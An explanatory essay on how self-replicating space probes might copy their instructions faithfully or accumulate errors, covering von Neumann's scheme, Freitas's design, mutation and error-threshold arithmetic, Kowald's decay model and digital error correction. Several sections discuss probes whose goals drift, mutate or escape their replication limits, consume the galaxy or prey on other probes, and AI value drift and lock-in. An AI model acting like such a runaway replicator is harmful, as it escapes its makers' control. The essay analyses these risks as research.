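# Copying accuracy and rushed launches in self-replicating space probes

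## What a self-replicating probe copies, and where errors can enter

A self-replicating probe, or von Neumann probe, is a spacecraft that can build working copies of itself from material it finds at its destination. Nobody has built one. The idea is attractive because the makers pay only for the first craft, which flies to another star, mines a moon or an asteroid, builds more probes and sends them on. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (Wiley, 2011) cites estimates of 4 million to 300 million years for such probes to fill the galaxy, a short time compared with the galaxy's age. Much of the literature stems from the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why humans see no sign of other civilisations when such probes could have reached the Solar System long ago.

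Errors can enter a self-replicating probe's instructions before launch or during copying. Suppose two rival powers each have a probe ready to launch. One launches at once, with a rule for protecting inhabited worlds that covers only life resembling Earth's. A year of testing would have caught this mistake. The craft launched from home is the seed probe, and all the probes that descend from it are its lineage. Every accurate copy has the same faulty rule, at every star the lineage reaches. The other power tests its probe for a year and launches it with the right rule. But copying then continues for thousands of generations where no maker can watch, and a copying error may damage an instruction in the next probe.

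Writers disagree about what makes self-replicating probes dangerous. Some expect probe lineages to mutate or wear out, while others hold that engineers can make copying practically exact. Still others worry more about the launch race itself or about competition among probes at the frontier, the outer edge of the settled region. These views all depend on what a probe has to copy.

### Von Neumann's scheme

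The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the logic of machine self-replication in the late 1940s. The obvious plan is a machine that inspects itself and duplicates what it finds. Von Neumann thought this needlessly hard, because the parts of a machine connect in every direction and it is difficult even to check off the ones already done. A linear tape is much easier to copy. The machine therefore carries a description of itself on a tape, and it has three working units, which *From Idea to Reality*, a history of early work on self-reproducing machines, lists as a building unit, a copying unit and a control unit. They work in this order:

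1. The control unit starts the copying unit, which duplicates the tape without interpreting it.
2. The control unit starts the building unit, which reads one copy of the tape and assembles the machine it describes from parts in the surroundings.
3. The control unit attaches another copy of the tape to the new machine and releases it.

If the tape describes these same three units, the offspring can repeat the whole process. The description is used twice, once as instructions to carry out and once as text to copy. If the tape were not copied, the line would end with the first offspring, which would have no tape to build from. *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* (2018) likewise states that a machine that builds its double but does not copy the instructions has not replicated.

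A useful machine also carries something besides its copying equipment. Von Neumann allowed for this by adding another unit, which could be any device, to the machine and its description to the tape. On a probe, this payload would include the telescopes and the mission goals. Von Neumann then considered the effect of one random change. Damage to the building, copying or control unit usually stops reproduction. A change in the part of the tape that describes those units leaves the next generation sterile. But if the change is in the part that describes the payload, the machine still reproduces normally and all its descendants carry the altered payload. Successful replication therefore doesn't show that the goals were copied correctly.

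A copying error can stop a replicator from reproducing or pass to its offspring, and a recent software experiment shows both outcomes. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) describes tiny language models that reproduce by writing out a string of text, the genome. A surrounding program runs this string as code, which trains a new model to write out the same string. The first genome was 1,791 bytes of almost entirely working code. Over three generations, 14, 15 and 14 of every 20 offspring were exact copies, and none of the altered ones could reproduce. Hintze then added 1,027 bytes of comments, which the models copy but the program never runs. This time an altered offspring survived, with "ever" changed to "evs." in a comment, and all 20 of its offspring inherited the change.

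### Freitas's probe of 1980

Freitas (1980), in *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe*, estimated the fuel, ore and energy requirements that von Neumann had set aside. Freitas scaled up Daedalus, the British Interplanetary Society's design for an uncrewed fusion starship, to a craft of 10.7 million tonnes, nearly all of it fuel. It would reach 12% of the speed of light and arrive at Barnard's star, six light-years away, after about half a century. There it would orbit a small moon of a giant planet and land 443 tonnes of machinery.

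That machinery could start building a new probe immediately, but would take 390,000 years to finish it. In Freitas's plan, it instead spends 500 years growing into a 346,000-tonne factory, which then takes 500 years to build each probe. The first copy therefore takes about 1,000 years, and each subsequent one takes 500, the figure later writers often use as the replication time. Freitas thought a well-maintained factory might last 5,000 years and launch nine probes, giving it a fan-out of nine.

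The counterpart of von Neumann's tape is a set of six memory stores, each holding a complete description of the probe and factory in about 9 × 10¹² bits. The factory's computers read two randomly chosen stores and consult a third if the two disagree. Three of the six are kept in rock vaults on the far side of the moon, in case of a catastrophe at the factory. Before a new probe leaves, the computers fill its six blank stores with data polled from at least three of the originals. Robots that Freitas calls Verifiers check the hardware by sampling ore, refined chemicals and finished parts and comparing them with the specifications.

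Freitas said explicitly that the design was meant to demonstrate plausibility and was not a blueprint. It assumes roughly a tenfold improvement on the space and manufacturing technology of 1980. Freitas estimated that a full rehearsal, in which the probe would replicate inside the Solar System before any craft left for the stars, would delay launch by about 1,000 years. This matters for the two rivals because a year of testing is enough to examine code and try out components, but far too little time for a probe of this kind to finish a single copy.

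### Data, machinery and behaviour

The blueprints, the programs and any written goals are digital data, so a computer can check whether a copy matches its parent bit for bit. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, calls this part of the copying problem "genetic integrity" and relies on error-correcting codes to preserve it.

Machinery is harder to copy accurately than data. The tools in a probe's factory make the tools of the next factory, and no cut, weld or measurement is exact. Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, argues that small inaccuracies can build up from one generation of tools to the next even while every bit in the computers stays correct. Ellery proposes a separate remedy for the hardware, precision measurement and calibration. Borgue and Hein (2020), in *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes*, propose a more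 modest design that avoids copying the most delicate parts. Their probe would replicate 70% of its own mass and bring its microchips from home. These chips would pick up no copying errors, but the supply would run out, so a lineage of thousands of generations would eventually have to make its own.

According to *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel*, the main challenge for a replicating probe's artificial intelligence is to adapt the design to whatever resources a star system offers. Parent and offspring should therefore sometimes differ, so comparing a probe with its blueprint is not enough by itself to distinguish a sensible adaptation from a fault.

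An AI that learns raises a further difficulty, because a thousand years of running a factory will have changed it. The offspring could receive the original version from storage, which loses the parent's experience, the parent's present version, which passes on whatever has changed, or a newly trained system. Hintze's work is relevant to this choice. Copying the weights, the numbers that determine what a model does, is exact, while retraining in every generation produces errors that later generations inherit. In one lineage, Hintze put 100 facts into the genome and selected for copying that was accurate and used few resources, with no reward for keeping the facts. After 300 generations, 26 of the 100 fact lines had mutated, and the model answered 84 of the 100 questions correctly.

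These were very small models, with at most about 1.2 million parameters, and the makers of a probe could just copy the file. But an exact copy guarantees only that parent and offspring start out alike. If the offspring keeps learning in a different star system, its behaviour can move away from the parent's even without a copying error. If the change affects the goals that a system acts on, and its makers did not intend it, it is usually called value drift.

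### Copying errors and seed errors

A copying error is a difference from the parent that arises while a copy is being made or stored. A seed error is a mistake in the goals, code or design that was present at launch. In the example, the careful power fears copying errors, while the hasty one has launched a probe that contains a seed error.

Safeguards against copying errors do not catch seed errors. If Freitas's design contained the faulty rule about inhabited worlds, all six memory stores would hold the same rule, and comparing them would reveal no discrepancy. The Verifiers compare parts with the specifications, so the parts would pass too. These measures raise replication fidelity, meaning how closely a copy matches its parent, and therefore preserve the mistake. To catch it, the makers need verification, which means testing or proving before launch that the goals, code and machinery are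 what they intend. Otherwise, they need a way to correct probes that have already left.

A seed error affects the whole lineage, while a copying error affects only the probe in which it arises and that probe's descendants. Copying depth is the number of copying steps between the seed probe and a given descendant. If every site launches two probes and growth is even, an error at depth 1 passes to half of all later probes, and an error at depth 10 passes to about one in a thousand. The first few copies therefore deserve almost as much checking as the seed probe.

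Some cases belong under both headings. For example, a bug present in the copying software at launch is a seed error that raises the rate of copying errors from then on.

### How many mutants to expect

Let *u* be the chance that one copying step introduces an alteration. If the steps are independent and later errors do not happen to undo earlier ones, two formulas follow:

- A probe at copying depth *g* is unaltered with probability (1 − *u*)^*g*.
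- *N* copying events produce about *uN* new alterations.

After 300 steps, 74 of Hintze's 100 fact lines were intact, so the first formula gives a *u* of about one in a thousand per line per step.

Freitas borrowed the rate *u* = 10⁻⁶ from gene mutation. A lineage making hops of ten light-years would cross a galaxy 100,000 light-years wide in roughly 10,000 generations, so *g* is 10,000. Wiley estimates that *N*, the number of replication events, is close to the number of stars in the galaxy, about 10¹¹. With these values, (1 − 10⁻⁶)^10,000 is about 0.99, so about 99% of the probes in that generation still match the seed probe. About *uN* = 100,000 alterations arise across all replications.

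The 99% figure means that a colony picked at random at that depth would very probably have the original instructions. The 100,000 figure means that at least one mutant almost certainly exists somewhere. Which matters more depends on what a mutant can do. If an altered probe spoils only the star system it lands in, 99% is a good result, but if a single one could outbreed or attack the others, 100,000 opportunities is a great many.

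Most altered probes in this example would have inherited their alteration. In the 10,000th generation, about one probe in a hundred carries a change, but only one probe in a million acquired it in its own copying step.

Freitas estimated that at a mutation rate of 10⁻⁶, significant evolution would need at least a million generations, or about a billion years, while exploring the galaxy would take about ten million years. The first waves of probes should therefore evolve very little. That is a fair conclusion about a typical line of descent, but at the same rate the lineage as a whole would still produce 100,000 alterations. Von Neumann's analysis suggests that many would be harmless and many fatal. Nobody knows what share would change a probe's goals while leaving its copying intact, but if it were one in a thousand, a hundred lines with altered goals would begin.

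The required copying accuracy also depends on which of the two questions is asked. To keep 99% of probes unaltered at depth 10,000, the chance of an alteration per copying event, *u*, can be as high as 10⁻⁶. For a 99% chance that no alteration arises anywhere in 10¹¹ copying events, *u* must be about 10⁻¹³, which is ten million times stricter. For one of Freitas's memory stores, which holds 9 × 10¹² bits, these limits correspond to error rates of about 10⁻¹⁹ and 10⁻²⁶ per bit per copying event, respectively.

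Both targets are based on the assumption that errors occur independently, as cosmic ray strikes do. But a fault in the copying software that is triggered only by a rare condition, such as an unusual ore, would cause the same error in every probe that met that condition.

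## The view that probe lineages will mutate or wear out

Researchers have given two separate arguments that copying will eventually ruin a lineage of probes. Carl Sagan and William Newman argued in 1983 that an altered probe might start to replicate without limit and consume the galaxy. Kowald argues that the probes' factories would get slightly worse in every generation until none could build another probe.

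### Mutants that escape their limits

In 1980 the physicist Frank Tipler argued that humans are probably alone in the galaxy, because no self-replicating probes have turned up in the Solar System. Sagan and Newman replied that no wise and cautious civilisation would risk building them. In Wiley's summary of their case, a mutation might lead probes to wipe out the home world, or to exceed any reasonable limit on their numbers until they had turned all the matter in the galaxy into copies of themselves.

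The argument holds even if such mutations are rare. A probe that loses a rule limiting it to nine copies can have more offspring than its siblings, and its offspring all inherit the loss. Natural selection therefore favours the error that the makers fear most. If a lineage began with one factory of the size Freitas planned, 346,000 tonnes, and doubled once per millennium, it would equal the mass of the Earth after only 54 doublings, or 54,000 years. The makers could not react quickly, since news of a mutant 1,000 light-years away would take 1,000 years to reach them.

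The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford had made a similar case in March 1982 in *Extraterrestrial intelligence*, a set of readers' letters in Physics Today about Tipler's argument. He pointed out that no template guarantees perfect copies and that cosmic rays would keep altering the probes. The probes' motivations might change, and they might compete with their makers for raw materials or come home and destroy the biosphere. Benford thought that a civilisation might still launch probes, but would have to keep them within a few hundred parsecs, or roughly 1,000 light-years. The galaxy could then contain thousands of these regions with little overlap.

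A cap on the number of generations could enforce such a boundary. *The prospect of von Neumann probes* (2022), a journal editorial, describes a counter modelled on telomeres, the ends of chromosomes that shorten as cells divide. Once the count runs out, the probe's memory degrades. However, cancer cells sometimes get around the biological version, and a probe with a broken counter would have more descendants than one with a working counter. The cap would therefore need other safeguards as well.

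According to Wiley, Tipler had already answered this kind of objection in the 1980 paper that Sagan and Newman were criticising. Tipler granted that mutation is dangerous, but argued that engineers, unlike evolution, have foresight and could build restrictions so deeply into a probe that any mutated offspring would be stillborn. Wiley adds that a simple checksum, a number calculated from the data to reveal changes, might be enough. In *Extraterrestrial intelligence* (1982), Tipler referred other critics to the 1980 paper and two later ones.

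*Self-replicating probes are imminent* (Ellery, 2022) proposes another restriction, which is to limit a probe's ability to inspect itself, redesign itself and write its own programs. A probe would need to do all three to exceed its programming. Ellery would also store the probe's control networks in read-only form so that they could not learn. But Ellery says that probes will need learning or evolution to adapt to very different star systems. A probe that cannot learn is safer but more likely to fail when it encounters an unfamiliar ore.

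### Are 100 billion copies a lot?

Wiley offers two comparisons to show that engineers could keep the risk of mutation low. One is a computer's main memory, where each bit is a tiny electric charge that leaks away, so the machine has to rewrite it many times a second. Together, the world's computers copy bits this way an enormous number of times, yet Wiley judges the rate of undetected errors to be negligible. The comparison is fair for data, but computers on Earth run for years rather than millennia, and people replace the parts that fail.

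Wiley also compares probe replication with cell division in the human body. A body goes through about 10¹⁶ cell divisions in a lifetime, and many people never get cancer. Exploring the galaxy would take 10¹¹ replications. Wiley concludes that even without any engineering, the risk of a runaway mutant anywhere in the galaxy would be about 1/100,000 of one person's risk of cancer.

Nicholson and Forgan (2013) reject this comparison in *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales*, because a probe probably has complex software and many parts that each correspond to a cell. They still agree with Wiley that fear of mutation would not stop every civilisation from building probes. Their objection matters a good deal when copying is measured in bits. A human cell holds about 12 billion bits of DNA, so a body copies roughly 10²⁶ bits in a lifetime. A lineage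 that used Freitas's description of 9 × 10¹² bits would copy about 10²⁴ bits while filling the galaxy, about a hundredth as many. With a blueprint of one petabyte, or 8 × 10¹⁵ bits, it would copy several times as many bits as the body does. Wiley's margin of 100,000 depends on counting a whole probe as one cell, so the case for safety must rest on engineers copying data far more accurately than cells do.

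Wiley also suspects that fear of mutants comes from a bias against machine intelligence. Wiley argues that an advanced probe would be at least as intelligent as a human and should notice if one of its offspring were dangerously abnormal. Anyone who cannot imagine the cancer scenario happening to a group of brilliant and wise human explorers should, in Wiley's view, dismiss it for probes too. But this safeguard works only if the parent's own judgement is intact, because a probe whose goals have changed may see nothing wrong with offspring that share the change.

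Wiley accepts that the answer depends on who builds the probes. Sagan and Newman's side imagines a civilisation slightly more advanced than humanity that recklessly adds self-replication to an otherwise ordinary spacecraft, while Tipler's side imagines a far older one that builds a brilliant probe for benevolent exploration. A hurried launch is much closer to the reckless case, so Wiley's reassurance is weakest for the rival that skips a year of testing.

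The claim that prudent civilisations would all refrain from launching probes is harder to defend than the claim that mutants are dangerous. Forgan (2019) argues in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes* that a galaxy-wide ban would require every civilisation to be united in purpose, which humanity has never been. Once the technology is good enough, a handful of individuals could launch a probe illegally. If runaway mutants were likely, one careless launch long ago could have led to them consuming the galaxy. The galaxy's survival is only weak evidence that such mutants are rare, because nobody would be alive to observe a galaxy they had consumed.

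### Probes that prey on other probes

A mutant could do great damage without consuming planets. In another letter in Physics Today, Henriette, John and Miroslav Nadj argued that some machines would eventually start to cannibalise others, which are a richer and more accessible source of material than rock. A probe's software would need a way to recognise its own kind, and the Nadjs thought this would inevitably break down. Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand suggested in 2005 that such predators might explain why humans see no probes.

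Wiley replies that predators would have trouble catching the original probes, which spread outwards at full speed. Predators are no faster, so those that arise east of the home world can never catch the probes travelling west. They can leave a "shadow", a region beyond them that the original probes never reach. Predators could enclose the whole expansion only if they arose independently in many places around the home world. Probes that stay behind in a settled system are easier targets than those at the frontier.

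Forgan modelled what happens where predators and ordinary probes do meet. The model uses the Lotka–Volterra equations, which biologists use for populations such as foxes and rabbits. For one star, with *R* ordinary probes and *P* predators, they are:

- d*R*/d*t* = *bR*(1 − *R*/*K*) − *dRP*
- d*P*/d*t* = *cRP* − *mP*

Ordinary probes multiply at rate *b* until they approach *K*, the number the system can support, and predators remove them at a rate set by *d*. Predators multiply at a rate set by *c* when they find prey, and die at rate *m*. In one basic run, Forgan set *K* at 20,000 probes and gave *c* and *m* equal values. The two populations rise and fall out of step, in cycles of roughly nine million years. The swings shrink with each cycle until the populations settle at about 1,000 ordinary probes and 430 predators.

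Forgan then linked 500 stars in a network and let both kinds of probe travel between neighbours. With very little travel, the populations took 200 to 400 million years to settle. When growth rates or resources varied from star to star, the populations kept fluctuating. Large numbers of ordinary probes survived in every run, so Forgan concluded that predators could not explain the missing probes. The size of the surviving population depends on the chosen rates, though. In the basic equations, ordinary probes settle at *m*/*c*, so predators that lived ten times as long without prey would leave 100 ordinary probes per star instead of 1,000.

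In *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, Chen, Ni and Ong (2022) got a very different result by dropping the assumption that predators need prey to survive. Since a mutant probe can probably still mine asteroids, they added a term that lets the predators grow on raw material, and another for a steady trickle of new mutants. In their model, the predators' numbers keep rising, and past a certain level they destroy ordinary probes faster than those can replicate. The original line goes extinct, and the mutants spread through the galaxy almost as quickly as the originals would have. This happens even if the mutation occurs only once.

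Both models start with predators already present, so neither shows how likely the necessary mutation is. Ellery thinks the mutation is very unlikely because a well-planned expansion needs only a couple of dozen generations. Chen and colleagues also leave out distance, so their result applies best to settled regions, where the two kinds of probe exist side by side. Combined with Wiley's geometry, this suggests that mutants could replace the original probes behind the frontier while the originals kept settling new stars ahead of them.

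Chen and colleagues warn designers about a seemingly natural safeguard, a "kill" code that stops a probe from gathering resources once it no longer recognises its own kind. The code ties foraging to self-recognition, so they argue that a single mutation might affect both and produce a predator that feeds only on the original probes. They support this step by analogy with viruses, in which changes to one trait can affect another. They judge the outcome by whether some kind of probe keeps multiplying. In their equations, the original probes survive if the predators eat only them, but die out if the predators can also mine rock, so a maker who wants the original goals to survive would judge the outcome differently.

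### Eigen's error threshold

A lineage can also lose its instructions without any mutant running wild. In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen worked out how accurately a molecule must copy itself if natural selection is to preserve its sequence. Suppose the original sequence has *L* symbols and the chance of a copying error is *u* per symbol (in the previous section, *u* was the chance per probe). Let σ be the number of times faster the original replicates than the average mutant. A copy is exact with probability (1 − *u*)^*L*, which is close to e^(−*uL*). The original survives only if its faster replication makes up for the copies it loses to mutation, so σ × e^(−*uL*) must be greater than 1. The longest sequence that selection can maintain is therefore:

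*L*max ≈ ln σ / *u*

Equivalently, a sequence of fixed length has a maximum tolerable error rate, called the error threshold. For a one-petabyte blueprint and originals that replicate ten times as fast as mutants, the threshold is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ errors per bit. If originals replicate a thousand times as fast, the threshold only triples.

Cells make very roughly one error per ten billion letters of DNA copied, even with proofreading and repair. A probe that copied its blueprint at 10⁻¹⁰ errors per bit, with no further correction, could maintain only about 23 billion bits, or 3 gigabytes. At that rate, a petabyte blueprint would pick up about 800,000 changed bits in every copy. Error-correcting codes can lower the rate by many orders of magnitude, so the threshold rules out only probes that store their blueprints carelessly.

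The same threshold applies to Sagan and Newman's mutants. A probe that has escaped its limits still needs working instructions for mines, furnaces and engines, and it has to copy them accurately in every generation. If copying is very poor, the mutants' line collapses too. Runaway replication is therefore most plausible at intermediate accuracy, where errors are common enough for a mutant to arise but rare enough for its line to survive.

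Selection protects only the parts of the blueprint that affect replication. Goals may have no effect on it, in which case σ is 1, ln σ is 0, and selection cannot preserve them at any error rate. They then depend entirely on accurate copying. A short written rule could still be fairly safe. At 10⁻¹⁶ errors per bit, a rule of 10,000 bits would change about once in 10¹² copies, which is more copies than filling the galaxy requires. But if the goals are spread across a trained network of 10¹³ bits, about one copy in a thousand would contain a changed bit, and it would be hard to tell which changes mattered.

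### Kowald's model of failing machinery

Perfect data would not be enough if the factory itself got worse. Kowald's model for this is the ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins. Ribosomes are themselves partly made of protein, so they help to build the next ribosomes. In the 1960s and 1970s, biologists worried that faulty ribosomes would build still faultier ones until the cell could no longer make proteins, a collapse known as an error catastrophe. Mathematical models showed that errors grow until the system fails if accuracy is below a critical level, but settle at a steady rate if it is above that level, where living cells normally stay.

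Kowald's concern is that offspring start out worse than their parent did, which is different from a single machine wearing out. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, expect an individual replicator to age or suffer damage after a finite number of replications. That limits how many offspring it can produce, but a worn-out parent may already have produced offspring as good as new.

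Kowald represents a probe's condition by its functional status *S*, which starts at 1 and falls by the same proportion in every generation *n*:

*S*(*n*) = *q*^*n*

With *q* = 0.95, each generation works 5% less well than the last. A worse factory also takes longer to build a probe, and if *S* falls to a critical level *S*d, it cannot build one at all. The replication time is:

*T*(*n*) = *k* / (*S*(*n*) − *S*d)

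Kowald sets *S*d at 0.1 and *k* at 425, which makes the first replication take 500 years, in line with Freitas's design. The probes travel five light-years at a time, at 1% of the speed of light, so each flight also takes 500 years. The equations then give these values:

| Generation | Distance from home (light-years) | Functional status | Replication time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 95% | 500 |
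| 10 | 50 | 60% | 850 |
| 20 | 100 | 36% | 1,640 |
| 30 | 150 | 21% | 3,710 |
| 40 | 200 | 13% | 14,900 |
| 44 | 220 | 10.5% | 91,000 |

The functional status drops below 10% in the 45th generation, and replication stops 225 light-years from home. The expansion slows down long before that. The first 100 light-years take 29,000 years and the next 100 take 114,000. Without any decline, the probes would cover 225 light-years in 45,000 years and keep going. Kowald suggests that the galaxy may contain many civilisations, each surrounded by a small sphere of failing probes, and that the Solar System lies outside all of these spheres.

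The size of the sphere depends heavily on *q*. With a 1% loss per generation and five-light-year hops, replication stops after about 230 generations, or 1,150 light-years. To cross the galaxy, the probes would need a loss of about 0.01% or less. The number of generations matters just as much. At Kowald's 5% loss, a plan that needed only 24 generations would end with factories that still worked, though badly.

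Kowald calls this a toy model and does not claim that the 5% comes from engineering data. The formula also leaves out one of the two outcomes that biologists found, because *q*^*n* falls towards zero for every *q* below 1. A small change brings the other outcome back. Suppose that in every generation the factory measures its new machinery against the blueprint and corrects part of the shortfall, and that a worn factory corrects less than a good one:

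*S*(*n* + 1) = *qS*(*n*) + *rS*(*n*)(1 − *qS*(*n*))

Here *r* is the share of the shortfall that a factory in perfect condition could correct. With Kowald's values and an *r* of 10%, the decline stops at a functional status of 53% and replication time levels off at about 1,000 years, so the line can continue indefinitely. If *r* is below about 5.5%, the line still breaks down. A lineage of probes therefore has a critical accuracy, as ribosomes do, and its survival depends on whether the designers would choose an accuracy above that level.

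### Would designers choose too little accuracy?

Kowald thinks civilisations would wrongly, but rationally, choose to launch probes quickly rather than make their copying more accurate. This appears to be the earliest direct argument for that claim in the literature on probes. In Kowald's account, self-replicating probes grow out of ordinary industry. A civilisation develops machines to build a moon base, then machines to mine asteroids and make spare parts there, and then sends similar machines to nearby stars as scientific outposts or as part of a military early-warning system. If these machines can build a telescope or a power station, they need only the right blueprints to build another probe.

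The first few generations of probes are very valuable to their makers. Later ones are worth less, because distant stars are a smaller military threat, each new system adds fewer discoveries, and the results arrive long after the makers are dead. Kowald estimates that long-lived animals live at most 100 to 200 years, and that members of a species that had abolished ageing would still die from accidents or disease after about 1,000 years on average. Even a lifespan of a few thousand years, which is a generous guess, is far shorter than the time needed to cross the galaxy.

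The designers therefore want fast replication. If accuracy is too low, the factory turns out useless parts and never completes a probe. If it is very high, the factory spends time on inspection, rejects more parts and has to build extra machines for checking. An accuracy between these extremes gives the shortest replication time. Kowald argues that it lies below the critical accuracy, because designers who do not need a lineage to last for ever can always relax the standard a little and save time. They will choose somewhat more accuracy than the fastest design has, so that the probes reach the stars they care about, but not enough to make the lineage permanent.

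Several other writers agree that civilisations have short planning horizons. In the Physics Today letters, the astronomer Frank Drake wrote that he would promote an interstellar mission only if it produced results in about 100 years, and the fusion researcher Michael Gerver pointed out that it is hard to raise $30 billion even for projects that produce results in 10 or 20. Unlike Kowald, they concluded that a civilisation this impatient would probably not build the probes at all.

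Kowald accepts that a durable probe is possible but argues that nobody would have a reason to build one. The weakest step in the argument is the inference that a designer with a short horizon would choose an accuracy below the critical value. Relaxing the standard saves time only if inspection is what slows the factory down at that point. If faulty parts and repairs take more time than inspection, greater accuracy makes replication faster. Kowald draws the curve from general reasoning, without data on where the fastest design would fall. If that design were above the critical accuracy, even an impatient designer would build a probe that lasts.

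Measurement may also take less effort than Kowald supposes. In a discussion on Centauri Dreams, a blog about interstellar flight, one reader argued that manufacturing variations do not pass to the next generation, because each new probe is built from the stored blueprint and not from its parent's worn parts. This is true only if the factory can measure what it makes. It does not need to inherit a ruler to do so, because the wavelengths of light that atoms emit are the same around every star. Each generation can use them to set a new standard of length and check its tools against the numbers in the blueprint. Ellery's answer to Kowald relies on error-correcting codes, which keep those numbers intact but cannot correct a badly cut part. Another reader in the same discussion thought that renewing the hardware would be far harder than renewing the data, since making hardware today depends on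 an entire planet's division of labour.

The better design depends on how far ahead the designers plan. Suppose one civilisation launches Kowald's probe, which makes its first copy in 500 years and declines by 5% per generation. A rival launches a durable probe, which takes 750 years for every copy and does not decline. Kowald's probe leads at first, but never by much more than 1,000 years. After about 17,500 years, some 70 light-years from home, the durable probe overtakes it for good. Designers who care only about the next few millennia would choose Kowald's probe. Kowald says that even a large error in the estimated lifespan would not change the argument, but in this example designers with a horizon of 20,000 years would choose the durable probe.

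Some designers may well plan that far ahead. Wiley suggests that old civilisations could become largely computerised and travel on the same ships that explore the galaxy, which would give the designers a personal interest in the hundredth generation. Small groups may also become able to afford a probe. Tipler estimated in the Physics Today exchange that one travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would cost about $10¹⁴, but that falling prices could reduce this to $10¹¹ in 400 years. Kowald's argument works only if every civilisation, and every group able to pay, chooses the less accurate design, because a single durable lineage can fill the galaxy even though the hasty ones all stop within a few hundred light-years.

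So Kowald's argument is better at explaining what an average builder would launch than what would eventually occupy most stars. It is still relevant to the danger of a race, because the first probes to reach nearby systems could be the poorly made ones.

### Could a probe make its first copy?

All these arguments start from a probe that can replicate at least once. Marinko (2026), in *A Metallurgist’s Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes*, questions that starting point on the basis of a career in industrial process engineering. The usual account says that a probe "mines local material and builds a copy", and for Marinko this short phrase hides the hardest part. There are four problems:

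- **Concentrating the ore.** On Earth, engineers separate useful minerals with the help of gravity, water and air. An asteroid has almost no gravity and no air, and its fine, electrically charged dust clings together. Nobody has demonstrated magnetic or electrostatic separation in microgravity on an industrial scale.
- **Making metal.** Smelting needs carbon or hydrogen, and furnaces need heat-resistant linings. The linings are themselves made in furnaces, so a probe has to get this loop started from raw rock without losing any of its chemicals.
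- **Making everything else.** A NASA study of 1980 assumed that a self-replicating factory could make 90 to 96% of its own parts. The rest includes semiconductors, precision bearings, sensors and wire insulation, which are among the hardest things to make.
- **Surviving the trip.** Radiation damages materials, metals creep, and solder joints slowly change. Engineers have experience with spacecraft that have worked for about 50 years, while a slow interstellar flight could take tens of thousands.

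The few percent of its mass that a factory can't make itself would become a huge burden for a large lineage. If a 100-tonne factory makes 96% of its own mass, each copy needs 4 tonnes of parts from home. For 10¹¹ copies, the makers would have to supply 400 billion tonnes.

Marinko asked readers for a flowsheet, a step-by-step plan of every material and process, for turning asteroid rock into finished iron parts without supplies from Earth. Nobody posted one, but several readers had partial answers. Some asteroids contain metallic iron and nickel, which a probe could collect with magnets and would not need to smelt from ore. A rotating factory would provide artificial gravity. Carbon-rich asteroids contain organic compounds, and a factory could make methane from carbon and water and turn it into plastics with ordinary chemistry. Glass or silicon dioxide might serve as insulation. Other readers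 pointed out that living things already replicate from raw materials and engineered organisms might do some of the work.

Semiconductors remain the hardest item to make, and one otherwise optimistic reader called them by far the biggest hurdle. Ellery proposes to avoid them by building electronics from vacuum tubes, along with 3D-printed motors and circuits. These are larger and simpler than modern chips, so a factory could make them more easily from local material, but Ellery presents them as technology still under development.

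The ageing problem depends largely on speed. Freitas's probe would fly for half a century, roughly as long as the Voyager spacecraft have lasted. Kowald's would spend 500 years on each flight, ten times longer than any spacecraft has worked. A reader suggested embedding the probe in ice to protect it from radiation, but this would not prevent creep or joint failure.

Marinko's objections partly conflict with Kowald's. A factory that can make its own furnace linings, bearings and electronics from raw rock must already control its processes very closely. The harder the first copy is to make, the less designers can save time by accepting poor accuracy, and the more likely it is that any probe able to replicate once could do so many times.

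## The view that copying can be made practically exact

Digital data need not degrade over the generations, even if machinery wears out. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman ask whether artificial general intelligence (AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person) could keep a set of values in force for millions or even trillions of years. They argue that digital error correction would make accidental changes to stored values extremely unlikely, even over billions of years. They extend this argument to settlers in distant galaxies, who could not stay in touch but could keep the original values if each expedition corrected enough errors. The result would be lock-in, meaning that some values or institutions would be very unlikely ever to change.

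The three are confident that information can be preserved, but less sure that an AI's goals would survive what it learns. If they are right about information, damaged data would not produce the mutants that Sagan and Newman feared.

### From majority votes to error-correcting codes

The simplest kind of error correction is to store three copies of every bit and use the majority value. Suppose each copy independently has probability *p* of being wrong. The vote fails only if at least two copies are wrong, which has probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³. If *p* is 1%, the vote is wrong about 0.03% of the time with three copies and about 0.001% with five. The chance of failure falls exponentially as the number of copies grows.

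Error-correcting codes give similar protection for much less storage. For example, a computer can arrange 64 bits in an eight-by-eight grid and add an extra bit for each row and column to record whether it has an odd or even number of ones. If a bit in the grid flips, one row and one column no longer match their extra bits, and the error is where they cross. This corrects any single flip with 25% more storage, compared with 200% more for keeping three copies.

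In 1948 Claude Shannon worked out how far such savings can go. It might seem that an ever smaller chance of error must require ever more storage per bit. Shannon's noisy-channel theorem shows that it does not, provided that the data come in long enough blocks. If each stored bit is wrong with probability *p*, the minimum storage per bit of data is:

1 / (1 − *H*(*p*)), where *H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

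For a *p* of 1%, this is about 1.09. With slightly more storage than that, a good enough code can make the chance of losing any data as small as desired. Shannon's proof does not show how to build such codes, but the best modern ones come close to the limit.

All these methods depend on data being digital. A bit has only two valid values, so a computer can restore a slightly damaged signal to the nearer one. This doesn't work for a length or a voltage that may take any value, because there is no fixed set of valid values to restore it to. The numbers in present-day AI systems are digital, so error-correcting codes can protect them.

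### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

A computer also has to read, compare and rewrite its data, and the circuits that do this can fail, including the one that counts the votes. Von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, studied machines in which every part gives the wrong output with probability *ε* each time it operates. Suppose three identical machines each give a wrong answer with probability *η*, and an equally unreliable part takes the majority. The new chance of error is:

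*η*\* = *ε* + (1 − 2*ε*)(3*η*² − 2*η*³)

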